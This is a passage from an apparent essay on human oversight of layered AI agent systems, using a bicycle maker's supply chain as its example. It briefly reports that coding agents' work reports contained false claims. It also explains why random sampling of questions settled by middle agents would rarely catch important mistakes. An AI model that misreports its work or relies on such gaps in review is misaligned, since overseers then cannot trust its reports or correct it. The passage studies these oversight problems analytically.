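Some filtering loses no information. If all five of the bicycle maker's workers ask how many frames the company wants, a middle agent can merge their questions into one. Filtering becomes dangerous when the middle agent answers a question without the information it needs. If it tells the worker on supplier C to ignore order size, the question, like the footnote, never reaches the manager, and the table still shows $62.

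A person could check a sample of the questions that the middle agents had settled, but important mistakes would be rare among them. With two layers, a random sample of 20 of the 989 questions settled in an hour would have about a 4% chance of including an important mistake. At two minutes per question, reviewing the sample would also take 40 minutes, longer than answering the ten questions that reached the person.

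### People at every level, or only at the top?

People at more levels would add local knowledge as well as the accountability that Critch and Krueger wanted. Anthropic advises its teams to write everything down, because agents can't learn from a conversation in a hallway. The warehouse supervisor may know that builders are repairing half the racks but never have written it down. The agents could learn this by asking the supervisor, but the purchasing manager might not know.

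However, a person with local knowledge may not see the whole plan. If the manager has just agreed to rent a second warehouse, the supervisor's accurate answer of 400 frames could lead the company to choose the wrong supplier. Someone at the top can weigh price against storage, or one department's needs against another's. The work of Wang and colleagues gives a related reason for an overview, since the best question to answer first depends on all the others.

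Having a person answer questions only at the top can also be faster if agents then ask fewer questions. Waiting for a person matters less when an agent asks early and has other work to do, but it can hold up the whole task if everything depends on one answer. Putting people at the middle levels would not end omissions either, since March and Simon described uncertainty absorption in human organisations.

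None of these studies compares a hierarchy with people at several levels to one with people only at the top. A sensible arrangement would probably send each question of fact to whoever has the information, and each choice between goals to whoever is responsible for the whole. The supervisor would then answer the question about space, and the manager would decide whether a lower price justified renting more. This would require people at more than one level, but not a separate person for each agent.

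### The failure conditions in present practice

ARCHES warned that HHL might fail to reduce risk if institutions involved too few people, and some present practice fits that warning. Anthropic had no one direct the Fermat run, though the proof checker made human review of each step unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust when its customer-service agents pass a case to staff, so the amount of human oversight depends partly on how many people are available. Some Anthropic teams instead set daily limits that fit the agents' work to the people who review it. None of these examples shows a company leaving people out to avoid accountability, the other motive that Critch and Krueger suggested.

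The condition that people fail to understand the AI systems also applies in part. Agents now write in ordinary language, but people can still misjudge what agents have done. Coding agents' work reports contained false claims, and participants using the linked checklist missed wrong answers.

The remaining two conditions are about people who lack the motivation to prevent unprecedented catastrophes, or who feel uncomfortable reporting their concerns. Anthropic's advice on human–agent teams covers quality, trust and workload, but not what an employee should do about a danger that nobody has seen before. Researchers would have to ask the people who answer the agents' questions whether they look for such dangers and feel free to report them.
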